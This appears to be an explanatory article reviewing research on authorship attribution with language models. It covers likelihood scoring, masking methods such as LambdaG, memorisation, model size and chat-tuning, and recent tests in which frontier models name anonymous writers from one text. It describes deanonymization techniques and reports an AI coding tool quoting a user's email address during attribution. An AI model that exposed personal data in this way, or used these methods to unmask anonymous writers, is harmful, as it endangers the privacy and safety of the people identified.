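| Fiction, English | 3 to 14 | 71.4% | 57.1% |
| Fan fiction 2018, English | 5 to 20 | 70.5% | 62.7% |
| Fan fiction 2019, English | 9 | 89.0% | 76.1% |
| The same, with some authors missing from the list | 9 | 76.1% | 60.6% |
| Fan fiction, French | 5 to 20 | 55.2% | 41.4% |
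| Fan fiction, Italian | 5 to 20 | 61.7% | 34.7% |
| Fan fiction, Polish | 5 to 20 | 51.9% | 42.3% |
| Fan fiction, Spanish | 5 to 20 | 74.4% | 35.3% |

The fan fiction tests gave the model seven texts per candidate, each cut to at most 384 tokens, so it had fewer than 2,700 tokens of each candidate's known writing. In the 2018 set, all the disputed stories were based on one fictional world and the known stories on others, which limited how much shared characters and places could help identify the author.

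The style transfer score had its largest leads in Italian and Spanish. Even an LLM trained mainly on English is trained on a lot of text in other major European languages, whereas style embeddings need texts labelled by author in each language. Two of the seven embeddings were trained on several languages, but they also did worse than the LLM in every language tested.

An accuracy of 21.5% on the emails is much better than guessing from a list of 26 or 72 candidates, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. Many of the messages were short, and the collection contains errors.

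The largest model used for verification was a Mistral LLM with 24 billion parameters. Miralles-González and colleagues report F1, a score that combines false acceptances and false rejections. Guessing on evenly balanced pairs gives an F1 of about 50%. Averaged over eleven sets of pairs, the style transfer score reached 74.9% with the ten comparison texts and 70.3% with the no-sample correction. The best style embedding scored 70.2%, and the better of two methods that prompt the same LLM for a verdict scored 57.3%.

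With the comparison texts, the method scored best on nine of the eleven sets. On the two sets of Reddit posts with the strictest topic control, it scored 68.3% and 68.7%, about four points above the best embedding. The two sets where it lost were also from Reddit, but had weaker topic control or none.

The comparison isn't entirely even. The embeddings are much smaller and faster, and Miralles-González and colleagues had no large ones to test. Some of the embeddings may have seen the test collections in training. The ten comparison texts came from the same collection as the disputed text, but an investigator with one anonymous letter might struggle to find ten suitable letters by other people.

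### Why the first tokens carry most of the benefit

Miralles-González and colleagues also measured how much the sample helps at each position in the disputed text, compared with having no sample. On the Reddit posts, the benefit was much larger for the first few tokens and then levelled off.

When a model has read only two words of a text, a page by the same person can greatly improve its predictions. By the hundredth word, the model has already seen in the text whether the author writes long sentences, avoids capitals or likes exclamation marks, so the sample helps less. Gzip adapts to the disputed text in much the same way.

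The sum in Hu and colleagues' derivation shows where this leads. Suppose *a* wrote $x$, and *b* is a rival. If $x$ is long enough to give away its author, only the terms for *a* matter, and for an ideal predictor

$$\frac{P(x\mid s_a)}{P(x\mid s_b)}\approx\frac{P(a\mid s_a)}{P(a\mid s_b)}$$

The disputed text has dropped out of the right-hand side. If *a*'s sample gives *a* a probability of 20%, and *b*'s sample gives *a* a probability of one in a million, the odds settle at around 200,000 to 1, or 17.6 bits, however much longer $x$ becomes. (If the samples really were sufficient, as Hu and colleagues assume, the denominator would be zero and the odds would have no limit.)

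Author-specific models don't have this ceiling. Their weights stay fixed while they score a text, so a model trained on another candidate's writing keeps making the same mistakes throughout. With in-context conditioning, once the disputed text is long enough, an investigator will gain more from a longer sample of a candidate's writing than from more of the disputed text.

A sample by any author would provide some of the early benefit, because without an example the model has little indication of what kind of text should follow the plain version. This is probably one reason subtracting the score from other people's texts worked better than subtracting the score from no sample. The no-sample correction also favours short texts, because the first few tokens make up more of their average. A single threshold will therefore accept short pairs too readily.

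### What an anonymous writer would have to hide

In-context conditioning requires a known sample of the writer's work, a candidate list that includes them and a model that returns probabilities for the text in its prompt. It doesn't depend on the writer's name or on having any of their work in the model's training data, so keeping a person's blog out of training sets would not stop someone from pasting one of its posts into a prompt.

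The published accuracies may be somewhat too high for people whose writing the model has never seen, because neither Hu and colleagues nor Miralles-González and colleagues limited their tests to such writers. Old film reviews, blogs and Reddit posts are all likely to appear in training data. How easily a writer can be identified also depends on what they write. One review was usually enough to pick out a reviewer from ten, while attributions of emails from dozens of employees were wrong about four times out of five.

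Staying off the candidate list is still an effective defence, but software can now help to draw up the list. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an LLM agent that extracts key information from an anonymous text, searches for possible authors, and compares their writing with the text. The comparison uses measurements of style and the LLM's assessment, not log-probabilities. An investigator could instead take the names the agent finds and score a sample from each with in-context conditioning.

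## Is the signal style, subject matter or memorised text?

A candidate's known writing can make a disputed text more predictable for reasons other than the candidate's style. Suppose the next token in a disputed letter has a probability of 0.04 under A's model and 0.01 under B's, which adds 2 bits to the case for A. If the token is *whilst*, A may use that word habitually. If it is *sourdough*, A's known writing may just be about baking. If A's model was trained on the letter, the higher probability may come from memorisation, whatever the token is.

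Log-probabilities alone don't show whether the signal comes from style, subject matter or memorised text, so an investigator has to change the test to find out. Choosing known and disputed texts on different subjects, or replacing the content words with placeholders, removes most of the effect of a shared topic. The effect of a shared genre is harder to remove because genres such as letters and news reports also differ in their pronouns and punctuation, so the two texts should ideally come from different genres as well. To rule out memorisation, the investigator can use texts that were unpublished when the model was trained.

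### Retraining on some of the words

Stropkay and colleagues made three altered versions of their eight novelists' books to find out which words carried the signal. One kept the content words and replaced every function word with the same placeholder, one did the reverse, and one replaced each word with its part of speech. They trained models on each version and tested whether an author's model had a lower loss on that author's held-out books than on other authors' books. The table shows where the difference was clear (p < 0.001).

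| Novelist | Content words | Function words | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austen | yes | no | yes |
| Baum | yes | yes | no |
| Dickens | yes | no | yes |
| Fitzgerald | yes | yes | no |
| Melville | no | no | no |
| Thompson | no | yes | no |
| Twain | yes | yes | no |
| Wells | yes | yes | yes |

That makes six authors out of eight for content words, five for function words and three for parts of speech. With the more common threshold of p < 0.05, the counts would be seven, six and four.

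The test compares one model's loss on different books, and some books are hard for any model to predict, so these results are not counts of correct attributions. Melville fails all three tests, perhaps because his prose is difficult even for a model trained on it. That model could still predict his books better than the other seven models do, which is all that attribution requires.

The result for parts of speech may also be too pessimistic. Stropkay and colleagues stopped training on the original text at a loss of 3.0 nats per token. There are only a few dozen parts of speech, and guessing evenly among 40 of them gives a loss of about 3.7. If the same stopping rule applied, the models trained on parts of speech could have finished training before they learned much grammar.

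Models trained on only content words or only function words distinguished the authors less well than models trained on the full text. The difference between the content-word and function-word models was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), so there is little reason to rank one above the other. The content words also included characters' names, which recur in a series like the Oz books.

### Do nouns carry more information than function words?

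Huang and colleagues used their fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 to calculate perplexity from one class of words at a time. They found that content words, especially nouns, carry more information about the author than function words do. They present this as a challenge to the long-standing view in stylometry that function words are more informative.

In their preprint, Huang and colleagues use the word *baseball* to explain how a noun could be good evidence of authorship. Its frequency in a text mostly shows whether the text is about baseball, so counting it is a poor way to identify the writer. But a language model scores each occurrence in context. In an article about the sport, the word is about equally predictable for every candidate, so it is weak evidence of who wrote the article. In an article about tax, most candidates' models would give it a low probability, but the model of a writer fond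 of baseball metaphors would not.

It's hard to know how much of the nouns' advantage comes from metaphors like this and how much from ordinary differences in subject. Masking URLs, characters' names and other obvious markers of topic gave the data some protection against the influence of subject. The film reviews had more protection because a reviewer rarely writes about the same film twice, while different reviewers often write about the same one, so words specific to a film are more likely to point to the wrong person. Accuracy on the reviews was still almost perfect. Subject could have contributed even there, since a reviewer who mostly watches horror films will keep using the vocabulary of horror.

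The finding also doesn't remove the main reason for using function words, which is that they stay stable across topics. Huang and colleagues split each collection into training and test texts at random, so a journalist who covered banking in the training texts probably covered it in the test texts too. Nouns could be the best evidence under those conditions and still be the worst when a suspect writes about a new topic.

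### Changing the topic between training and test

Many of the standard collections can't test this. *VALLA* (Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton, 2023) describes nine collections, of which four can provide test texts on new topics and only two can provide them in new genres. Blogs50, CCAT50 and IMDb62 can provide neither. The *Guardian* collection can provide both, but Huang and colleagues split it at random, as they did the others.

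Even a test labelled "cross-topic" may not fully separate topics. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) points out that such tests assume that topics with different labels are different. If the training texts include fan fiction about one school of wizards and the test texts are about another, they share much of their vocabulary despite their different labels. The paper calls this topic leakage. It can make a method that relies on topic look robust and change which method ranks first.

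The paraphrase-based score controls for the content of the disputed text without a special test set, but it does not control for differences in content between the candidates' samples.

Masking changes the texts themselves. Short strings of characters, which many older methods count, show most clearly why it is needed. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, the paper that introduces LambdaG, gives the example of "f th", which occurs in "if the" and "of the" but also in "elf theme" and "grief therapy". Its frequency therefore depends on both grammar and subject.

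An early masking method, TextDistortion, replaces every word with an asterisk unless it is on a list of very common words. POSNoise leaves unchanged a list of words and phrases that depend little on topic, such as conjunctions, pronouns and "on the other hand", and replaces most others with a symbol for their part of speech. "I got a new mascara that was impervious to makeup remover" becomes `I got a @ # that was @ to # #`, where `@` stands for an adjective and `#` for a noun. According to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, POSNoise clearly improves verification when the two texts come from different domains, but often makes it worse when they come from the same one. We would expect this if methods had been relying on shared subject matter.

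### LambdaG: comparing grammars

LambdaG is a verification method that applies likelihood attribution to masked text. It works as follows:

1. Mask the candidate's known writing, the disputed text and a collection of texts by other people with POSNoise, and split them into sentences.
2. Train an n-gram model on the candidate's sentences. It predicts each token from up to nine earlier tokens in the same sentence, with smoothing for sequences it has not seen.
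3. Draw the same number of sentences at random from the other people's texts and train a reference model on them. Repeat this 100 times.
4. For each token in the disputed text, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the candidate's model and its probability under each reference model, and average the 100 results.
5. Add up the averages for the whole text.

In symbols, the score is

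$$\lambda_G=\sum_k \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\log\frac{P(t_k\mid t_{<k};G_A)}{P(t_k\mid t_{<k};G_j)}$$

where $t_k$ is a token, $t_{<k}$ is the earlier part of its sentence, $G_A$ is the candidate's model, and $G_j$ is one of the $r$ reference models. Suppose the candidate's model gives *be* a probability of 0.4 after "enough to", and two reference models give it 0.1 and 0.2. The ratios are 4 and 2, or 2 bits and 1 bit, so the token adds 1.5 bits. A sequence that everyone uses, such as "of the", adds almost nothing because all the models predict it well.

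After calibration on pairs of known authorship, a positive score counts as "same author".

The researchers tested LambdaG on 10,904 cases, half of them same-author cases, from twelve English collections, including emails, chat logs, reviews and scientific papers. The known writing averaged between 139 and about 2,300 tokens per case, far less than the author-specific GPT-2 models had. LambdaG was more accurate than all seven other methods on seven collections and ranked second on four. Its accuracy ranged from 70.5% on news articles to 95.5% on chat logs.

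One of the other methods, a neural style embedding called LUAR, shows how much topic can matter. The researchers fine-tuned it on both the original and the masked versions of each collection:

| Collection | LambdaG (masked) | LUAR, original text | LUAR, masked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 70.5% | 81.2% | 58.3% |
| Film reviews | 79.6% | 82.7% | 77.1% |
| Blogs | 89.1% | 90.2% | 79.2% |
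| Cross-topic posts | 87.3% | 61.4% | 68.0% |

Masking lowered LUAR's accuracy by 23 percentage points on news, where each journalist presumably tends to cover the same subjects. Some of that drop may instead be because LUAR was originally trained on ordinary text, not masked text. But that can't explain the last row, where masking raised LUAR's accuracy.

The cross-topic posts come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In the same-author cases, one text is from a site about statistics and the other from a site about academic life. In the different-author cases, both texts are from the same site. A method that matched topics would therefore be wrong more often than right. LambdaG's 87.3% is good evidence that it detects something other than topic.

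A simpler method, which trains a classifier on the differences between the two texts, scored 93.9% on these posts. The classifier may have learned that a change of subject always means the same author in this collection. The texts were masked, but they still contained placeholders for equations, which are probably more common in posts about statistics. The same classifier scored 50.8% on Yelp reviews, about the same as guessing.

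### Why masking can help even when nouns are informative

Masking made LambdaG more accurate on all twelve collections, by 0.5 to 8 percentage points. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding about nouns, since masking discards the nouns themselves.

The difference probably comes from the models and the amount of text. In a 700-word training text, most nouns appear once or not at all, so an n-gram model can't learn how a particular person uses them. Replacing the nouns with a common symbol lets the model learn from the surrounding grammar. GPT-2 had already learned how English speakers use *baseball* before it was adapted to each author, and each author-specific copy then had tens of thousands of tokens or more from which to learn that person's habits. Nouns may contain more information about an author but be harder for a small model to use.

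Most of the signal that remains after masking is in the function words, the punctuation and their order. When the researchers replaced the part-of-speech symbols with plain asterisks, accuracy changed by less than three points on every collection, and sometimes rose.

Genre is still a problem. With academic papers as the reference texts, LambdaG's accuracy on chat logs fell by 27 points. In a similar test, the accuracy of an older method that also compares the candidate with other writers fell further, from 92% to 54%, which is close to chance. LambdaG's accuracy was also low on scientific papers (78.2%), where formal conventions leave less room for individual habits. These papers are also hard to attribute because each author's two papers are about 16 years apart on average. Editors may have changed the news articles, so some of the grammar in them may not be the journalist's.

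*Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* concludes that a person's grammar is like their gait, a set of unconscious habits that can identify them. The results support the claim that such habits exist and persist across topics, but they don't show that grammar alone can pick one person out of a large population. Even on the chat logs, LambdaG accepted 7 of 156 wrong candidates (4.5%), and at that rate it would accept about 45 wrong candidates out of 1,000.

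### Text the model has already seen

Masking the topic in a test set doesn't prevent a model from using memorised text. In the simplest case, one copy of a post is in the training texts and another is in the test texts, so the author's model can predict the second from memory without having learned anything general about the author. Tyo and colleagues found about 160,000 exact duplicates in the large blog collection from which Blogs50 comes.

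Famous novels are poor evidence about general-purpose models for a similar reason. An LLM trained on much of the web has probably been trained on *Moby-Dick* many times, along with essays that quote it. Suppose an investigator puts a passage from another Melville novel in the prompt and measures how well the model predicts a chapter of *Moby-Dick*. The passage may improve the prediction because both texts are in Melville's style, or because the passage makes the model more likely to recall *Moby-Dick*.

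A small amount of recall would dominate the result. A token that the model recalls with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.15 bits to the loss, while an ordinary token might add 4. If the Melville sample helps the model recall one extra token in ten, the average loss falls by about 0.39 bits per token. That is more than the difference between bloggers in Blogs50, which is roughly estimated at 0.28 bits per token.

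Huang and colleagues rely on their models' shared starting point to cancel out contamination. This works only if memorisation lowers the loss equally under every model. It may not, since fine-tuning on one writer's texts could strengthen memorisation of that writer's other texts more than fine-tuning on a stranger's would. The risk is probably small for their data, because GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, which are unlikely to include many of the test texts.

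Stropkay and colleagues avoided the problem of memorisation by training their models from scratch. When they held out *Moby-Dick*, they trained the Melville model only on his other books, so it couldn't have memorised the novel. Eight famous novelists are therefore a reasonable test for these models, but would be a bad one for a chatbot.

Training from scratch doesn't remove overlap in subject matter, however. Melville's list treats the two volumes of *Mardi* as separate works, so a model could be trained on one volume and tested on the other. Twain's list includes both *Tom Sawyer* and *Huckleberry Finn*, which share their main characters. The two books from outside the Oz series are a better test of whether attribution depends on subject matter.

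For a general-purpose LLM, the cleanest test uses disputed texts published after the model's training data was collected. An investigator should check these texts for quotations and recycled passages. The candidates' older work may still be in the training data, which is acceptable if the question is what the model has learned about the candidates. The test also needs a control for topic, because new texts can share a topic with old ones.

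### Can style be separated from content?

These controls assume that an investigator can remove a text's subject and leave its style, which some researchers doubt. Miralles-González and colleagues cite Mikros and Argiri, who found that many supposedly topic-independent features varied with topic. They also cite Jafaritazehjani and colleagues, who found it hard to change a text's style without changing its content and concluded that the two may be entangled.

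Style and subject matter probably overlap to some extent. A recipe has more commands than a memoir, while a memoir has more uses of *I* and more past-tense verbs, and these differences remain after masking. Masking can also remove style, because a word that looks like subject matter can be a stylistic habit, as in the baseball metaphor. The choice of subject is partly a habit too. If someone brings every argument back to the Roman Empire, that tells us something about them that we couldn't learn from a list of function words.

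Some evidence suggests that style can be separated from subject matter, though imperfectly. LambdaG was right in 87.3% of the Stack Exchange cases even though topic favoured the wrong answer. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* also cites a study by Bischoff and colleagues, who trained a neural network to distinguish style from content. On a large set of cross-domain problems, methods based on unmasked strings of characters did no better than chance, but the network worked, as did replacing the less common words with asterisks.

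Both sides can be right, because style and content can overlap without being the same thing. The evidence suggests that an investigator can remove enough of the topic to recognise an author who has changed subject, but that this also removes some information about the author. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the case. If the suspect's known writing is all work emails and the disputed text is a ransom note, shared vocabulary is likely to mislead. But if an investigator is trying to identify who runs an anonymous blog about restoring church organs, a candidate's other writing about church organs is useful evidence.

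Ordinary next-token training does not require a model to separate style from subject matter or memorised text, so its probabilities combine all three. If an anonymous writer disguised only their punctuation and function words, the model could still use their other grammatical habits, their favourite subjects and any passages of theirs it had memorised.

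## Do better predictors attribute better?

If attribution is a by-product of prediction, better predictors should usually attribute better. Researchers can test this by changing the predictor while keeping the method, the candidates and the disputed texts the same. In most such tests on LLMs, larger models attribute better. Among older methods, though, a very poor predictor attributed texts better than much stronger ones.

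### The level of loss and the difference in loss

Attribution depends on the difference between the losses for two candidates, not on how low either loss is. When each candidate has a separate model, a better model of the true author increases that author's advantage. But a better network or training method usually improves the rival's model too. Since much of what the rival's model learns is ordinary English, it will often predict the true author's writing better, which reduces the advantage. The effect overall could be a larger or smaller advantage.

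The advantage also has to be large compared with its random variation from token to token. The table compares three invented predictors on a disputed text of 400 tokens, assuming that the tokens contribute independently. Losses are in bits per token.

| Predictor | Loss for true author | Loss for rival | Average gap | Standard deviation of gap | Chance that the rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
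| X | 5.00 | 5.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.3% |
| Y | 3.50 | 3.56 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.1% |
| Z | 3.50 | 3.52 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 16% |

Y and Z both predict the text much better than X does. Y makes far fewer attribution errors than X because its gap, though smaller, is steadier. Z makes far more errors than X.

A strong LLM could end up like Z, because it adapts to the disputed text and then gains little from the sample in its prompt. A simple model with fixed counts can't adapt, so a habit that is rare in the rival's sample counts against the rival each time it appears in the disputed text. This makes the odds too extreme, but it can still help rank the candidates correctly.

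The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that perfect models of the candidate authors would attribute at least as well as any others, but not that every step towards perfect models improves attribution.

### Larger models with the same method

Miralles-González and colleagues computed their style transfer scores with four LLMs of different sizes. The table shows the percentage of correct attributions.

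| Test | Gemma 1B | Llama 1B | Gemma 4B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction, English (PAN12) | 33.3 | 44.0 | 60.7 | 71.4 |
| Fan fiction 2018, English | 46.4 | 52.2 | 63.3 | 70.5 |
| Fan fiction 2019, English | 70.0 | 72.4 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| Fan fiction, French | 36.3 | 37.4 | 54.5 | 55.2 |
| Fan fiction, Italian | 30.7 | 41.4 | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| Fan fiction, Polish | 25.0 | 30.2 | 40.6 | 51.9 |
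| Fan fiction, Spanish | 42.7 | 53.3 | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| Company emails (PAN11) | 23.7 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 21.5 |

Accuracy rises with model size in all seven tests on fiction. The PAN12 percentages are consistent with a set of 56 disputed texts, of which the largest model would have attributed about 40 correctly and the smallest about 19. With so few texts, the gain in accuracy from 4 to 8 billion parameters could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the same pattern in all seven tests.

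The two models with 1 billion parameters differ by more than 10 percentage points in both Italian and Spanish, so training data or methods presumably matter as well as size. Larger models also tend to memorise more of their training text, which may well include old fan fiction.

The larger models did no better on the emails. Miralles-González and colleagues think this is probably because the collection is noisier than the others, with erroneous messages and candidate lists of irregular size. That is plausible, because even a perfect predictor can't use evidence that a text doesn't contain. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and a test on cleaned-up emails would be more convincing.

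In verification, the average F1 score with ten comparison texts rose from 67.4% at 1 billion parameters to 71.9% at 8 billion and 74.9% at 24 billion. The largest model beat the smallest on all eleven sets of pairs. The choice of correction mattered about as much as size. The 8-billion-parameter model with ten comparison texts scored slightly higher than the 24-billion-parameter model with the no-sample correction (70.3%).

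*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of size better, although the "authors" it identifies are families of AI models such as GPT and Claude. The method adapts one pretrained LLM separately to text from each of five families, then compares the likelihoods that the adapted copies assign to a disputed text. The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and trained each on 10,000 texts per family. Larger models generally attributed better. The gains were much larger when the disputed texts came from new subject areas or newer versions of the AI models than when they resembled the training texts. The full method is already right 99.7% of the time on familiar text, which leaves little room for improvement.

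Accuracy can also improve with no change to the predictor. When Ko and colleagues limited how much any single token could count, accuracy on text from newer versions rose from 78.2% to 82.8%, even though the adapted models, and so their log-losses, stayed the same. The limit probably helped by reducing random variation in the gap.

*AuthBench* (2026) finds that the best model size depends on the length of the text. It tests how well a model's embeddings retrieve other documents by the same author. On short documents, an embedding model with 278 million parameters put a correct match in its top five results 18.7% of the time, compared with 12.1% for a DeepSeek LLM with 7 billion. On the longest documents, the LLM led by 52.8% to 41.7%. This is only indirect evidence about likelihood attribution, because the method doesn't use the models' probabilities.

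### Base models and chatbots

Hu and colleagues ran their ten-candidate tests on film reviews and blog posts with twelve Llama models. For Llama 2, accuracy on the reviews rose from 80% with 7 billion parameters to 84% with 13 billion and 88% with 70 billion. On the blogs it rose from 79% to 81% and 88%.

Llama 3 doesn't show the same pattern. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised its accuracy on the reviews from 82% to 85% but lowered it on the blogs from 84% to 82%. The largest Llama 3 model also scored below the largest Llama 2 model on both collections, despite being newer. Most of these differences could be due to chance, since each figure comes from 100 trials. Reliably telling 85% accuracy from 88% would take about 2,000 separate trials per model. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models generally perform better, which the Llama 2 results support more than the Llama 3 results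 do.

The effect of chat-tuning is clearer. Developers train a base model to predict text, then turn it into a chatbot by training it further to give helpful answers. The table gives the accuracy of four base models and their chat-tuned versions.

| Model | Reviews, base | Reviews, chat | Blogs, base | Blogs, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 80% | 68% | 79% | 69% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 88% | 79% | 88% | 83% |
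| Llama 3, 8B | 82% | 69% | 84% | 68% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 85% | 79% | 82% | 79% |

The base model scored higher than its chat-tuned version in all eight comparisons, by about nine percentage points on average. Chat-tuning lowered scores by about 13 points for the two smaller models and about 6 for the two larger ones.

This result is easier to explain if attribution depends on predicting human writing than if it depends on general capability, since a chat-tuned model is more useful for most purposes. Training a model to write like a helpful assistant moves its probabilities away from how people write reviews and blog posts, so we expect its log-loss on those texts to be higher. Hu and colleagues compare the models by accuracy, not log-loss, so this explanation is an inference.

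The results for Code Llama, a set of Llama 2 models trained further on code, support the same conclusion. The model with 34 billion parameters got 75% on the reviews and 78% on the blogs, no better than the ordinary Llama 2 model with 7 billion.

### Compressors and small neural networks

Older experiments compared much weaker predictors. Khmelev and Teahan say they tried 15 compression programs on their 82 authors, and they list results for 13. A program called rarw got 71 right, just ahead of the Markov chain with 69. The programs rar, rk and gzip got 58, 52 and 50. Six more, including 7zip and a version of PPM, got between 36 and 47, and the last three got 17, 12 and 10.

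The Markov chain is a much worse predictor of text than PPM, because it looks only at the previous letter, while PPM can use the last several. Yet the Markov chain identified 23 more authors than the PPM program, as well as 19 more than gzip. It probably has three advantages:

- It has only about a thousand letter-pair frequencies to learn, and each author's known writing ran to at least 100,000 characters, which is plenty to estimate them.
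- It uses all of that writing, whereas gzip's window covers only the end of it.
- It doesn't adapt to the disputed text.

Among the compressors, better predictors weren't consistently better at attribution either. The PPM program and 7zip usually make smaller files than gzip, but they identified 46 and 39 authors correctly, compared with gzip's 50.

In Halvani and colleagues' verification experiments, PPM had the highest average AUC of five compressors, followed by gzip, bzip2, zip and LZW. The order was the same with all three formulas they tried for comparing file sizes. On student essays, however, gzip scored 0.587 and PPM 0.545 with the best formula.

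With the best formula, zip's average AUC was 0.657 and gzip's was 0.726, which is odd because the two normally use the same compression algorithm. The gap presumably comes from different settings or from the extra information zip files store about their contents. Either would matter more for short texts, where a few dozen bytes are a sizeable part of the file.

*Domain Specific Author Attribution Based on Feedforward Neural Network Language Models* (Ge and Sun, 2016) gives the full results of the experiment on online lectures, which compared small neural networks with n-gram models. Both predicted each word from the previous three. Mean perplexity was 67.3 for the neural networks and 69.0 for the n-gram models, a difference of about 0.04 bits per word. The neural networks predicted better on 12 of the 16 courses. They also identified the instructor from five sentences of a lecture more accurately,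 by 3.43% on average.

Prediction and attribution therefore both improved only slightly. But the perplexities measure only how well each course's own model predicts that course, and attribution also depends on how badly the other courses' models predict it. Given more than ten sentences, both methods were almost always right, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have been too easy.

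### How early in training does the difference appear?

A network's predictions improve during training, so testing the same network at different stages also varies the quality of the predictor. Stropkay and colleagues did this with the models of their eight novelists. After each epoch, they compared a model's loss on held-out books by its own author with its loss on books by the others. The difference was clear (p < 0.001) after one or two epochs for seven of the novelists, but only after 77 for Twain.

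An epoch in this experiment was 40 batches, so after one or two epochs the network had adjusted its weights only 40 to 80 times. It can't have learned much beyond which tokens are common, and its predictions must still have been very poor. So a model seems to pick up some differences between authors long before it predicts well. Bagnall also found a strong signal in character frequencies alone, after accidentally running a test with the recurrent layer switched off.

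These early results have the same weakness as the tests on altered text, because they compare one model's losses on different books. Twain's model may have passed late only because his books are hard to predict. The perfect attribution score does come from comparing different models on the same book, but those models were fully trained.

### The missing experiment

These results are good evidence that larger LLMs usually attribute better when the method stays the same, at least up to a few tens of billions of parameters. They don't show that lower log-loss is the reason, since larger models also memorise more and may use the samples in their prompts better. Log-loss is a poor guide when comparing different methods, since a Markov chain can attribute better than PPM despite predicting text less well.

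To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to measure prediction and attribution on the same texts. Some developers release copies of a model saved at many points in training, along with smaller and larger models trained on the same data. The researcher could use each of these models to attribute the same few thousand texts, all written after the training data was collected. The candidates' known writing would cover different topics from the disputed texts. For each model, the researcher would record the log-loss on the disputed text after the true author's sample, the gap between that and the loss after each rival's sample, how much the gap varies, and the attribution accuracy.

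The most informative comparison would be between a large model early in training and a small one late in training that has the same log-loss. If they attribute equally well, size matters only because it improves prediction. If the large model does better, something else about it must be helping. Following a single model through training would also show whether attribution accuracy keeps rising as the loss falls or levels off early. Levelling off early would mean that most of what the model learns afterwards improves its predictions for all the candidates about equally. None of the studies described here made these comparisons.

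## Is naming an author the same ability as predicting one?

In likelihood attribution, the investigator supplies the candidates and the model only scores them. In naming, someone shows the model a text and asks who wrote it, and the model has to produce the name itself. To do this, it must have learned in training to link a name with a way of writing or a set of subjects, and it must be able to use that link when answering a question.

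Suppose a woman has kept an unsigned blog for ten years and published nothing else. An investigator can put one of her posts in a model's context to condition its predictions on her writing. But no model could name her from her style, because no training text connects that style to her name.

### How the two abilities are related

In a model whose probabilities were all consistent with each other, Bayes' theorem would connect naming and prediction:

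$$\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(b\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid a)}{P(x\mid b)}\times\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

Here *a* and *b* are names, not writing samples. The left-hand side is the model's odds for *a* over *b*, given the text *x*. If a text is 1,000 times as probable under *a*'s byline as under *b*'s, and *b* writes ten times as much, the model should favour *a* by 100 to 1.

Real models needn't be consistent in this way. Bylines usually appear above articles and usernames above comments on web pages, so training presumably gives a model more practice at predicting text from a name than a name from text. Answering questions is another skill, which comes mostly from chat-tuning.

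### Asking a model and scoring with it

Hu and colleagues tried both approaches in tests with ten candidate authors. When they used log-probabilities, the chat-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was right 79% of the time on both film reviews and blogs. When they asked the same model which candidate wrote the text, it was right only 31% of the time on reviews and 22% on blogs.

OpenAI's models gave erratic answers to the same question. GPT-4-Turbo scored 34% on reviews and 62% on blogs, while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 69% and 47%. This may be partly because the prompt has to hold all ten samples at once. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

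A model's judgements about its own writing show a similar gap. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed the model two texts, one its own and one by a person or another model, and asked which it had written. Perplexity would have been a useful clue, because the model's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 80% of pairs of news highlights and 99% of pairs of longer continuations.

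The model's preference for its own text hardly followed relative perplexity. The correlation between the two was never above 0.16 and was usually in the wrong direction. In most cases the model would have done better by picking the text with the lower perplexity.

Ackerman and Panickssery also showed each model one text at a time and asked whether the model had written it. The chat-tuned model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human's in 52% to 66% of comparisons, depending on the collection. The base model was at chance on all four. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model probably learned during chat-tuning what its own output looks like.

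They also found a pattern of internal activity that was stronger for the model's own text than for human text. The pattern appeared in both the base and chat versions of the model, but only the chat version's answers varied with it. The base model seems to encode the difference without being able to use it in its answers.

### One text and no candidates

In April 2026, a test by the journalist Kelsey Piper gave the first public sign that newer models could name writers. She found that the reasons the model gave for its answers were often wrong.

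In November, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) followed with a much larger test in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave each model a single text and asked for the author's name, a list of supporting observations and a confidence level. The models had no candidate list, writing samples, web access or other tools. Desai and colleagues sent almost all queries through a programming interface rather than a chat app because, in an early run, Anthropic's coding tool had quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text that person had written.

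The 18,677 texts fall into two groups, both chosen so that a model could not simply have memorised the answer:

- Private texts, whose authorship was never public. Most are the 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020. One of the researchers had been a program co-chair of the conference, and only he had access to these reviews. Another 398 reviews came from members of the team and two PhD students.
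- Recent texts, which appeared online after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. They are 1,559 signed journal reviews, 1,258 Reddit comments, 206 stories and 120 papers on language processing.

Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model on every kind of text. It named the right reviewer for 55% of the ICML reviews, or 50% if the name had to match exactly. Picking one person from a list of 3,342 takes 11.7 bits of evidence, and Fable 5.2 had to name the reviewer without a list.

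The table compares four models on the ICML reviews and on the journal reviews, which are split by whether the reviewer cited their own work.

| Model | ICML reviews | Journal reviews with a self-citation | Other journal reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55% | 80% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 76% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38% | 76% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22% | 60% | 10% |

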